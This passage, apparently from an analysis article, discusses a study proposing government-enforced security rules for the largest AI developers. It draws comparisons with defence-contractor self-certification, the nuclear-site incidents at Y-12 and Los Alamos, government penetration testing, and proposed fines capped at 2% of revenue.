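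Researchers found that companies often fall short when they certify themselves. The Defense Department once let its contractors assess their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor logins, and the department later required independent assessments for many of them. Y-12 had a similar problem before the 2012 break-in, when NNSA relied heavily on the contractor's reports about itself. Regulators also need enough staff. The number of investigators enforcing the privacy rules for US health records fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose.

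The strictest option Mitch and colleagues set out would need a new law. Developers of the largest models would write security plans for defending against states, and government inspectors and hackers would test them. Government hackers can work for longer than the private testers companies usually hire. In one exercise, a federal team spent about eight months attacking a government agency's network, while a typical commercial test lasts two or three.

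Compliance with the proposal is easier to measure than the protection it provides, a weakness it shares with much of the laboratories' own record. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which industry's rules produced the best security. They also interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies, so their evidence on what the rules would cost developers is thin.

The study suggests fines starting at $10m for the worst failures, far more than the $3m penalty that NNSA proposed against the University of California in 2007, plus perhaps $5m a day until the company fixed them. But it also suggests capping total fines at around 2% of a company's annual revenue. For a developer with $20bn in revenue, the cap would be $400m, less than a year of security would cost at the lowest of the three rates above, so a company that thought only about fines might prefer to pay them.

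The regulator could also stop a developer from training or releasing models until it fixed the problem, which would be a stronger threat. Taxpayers covered most of the cost of the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos, but a private AI company would have to pay for its own.
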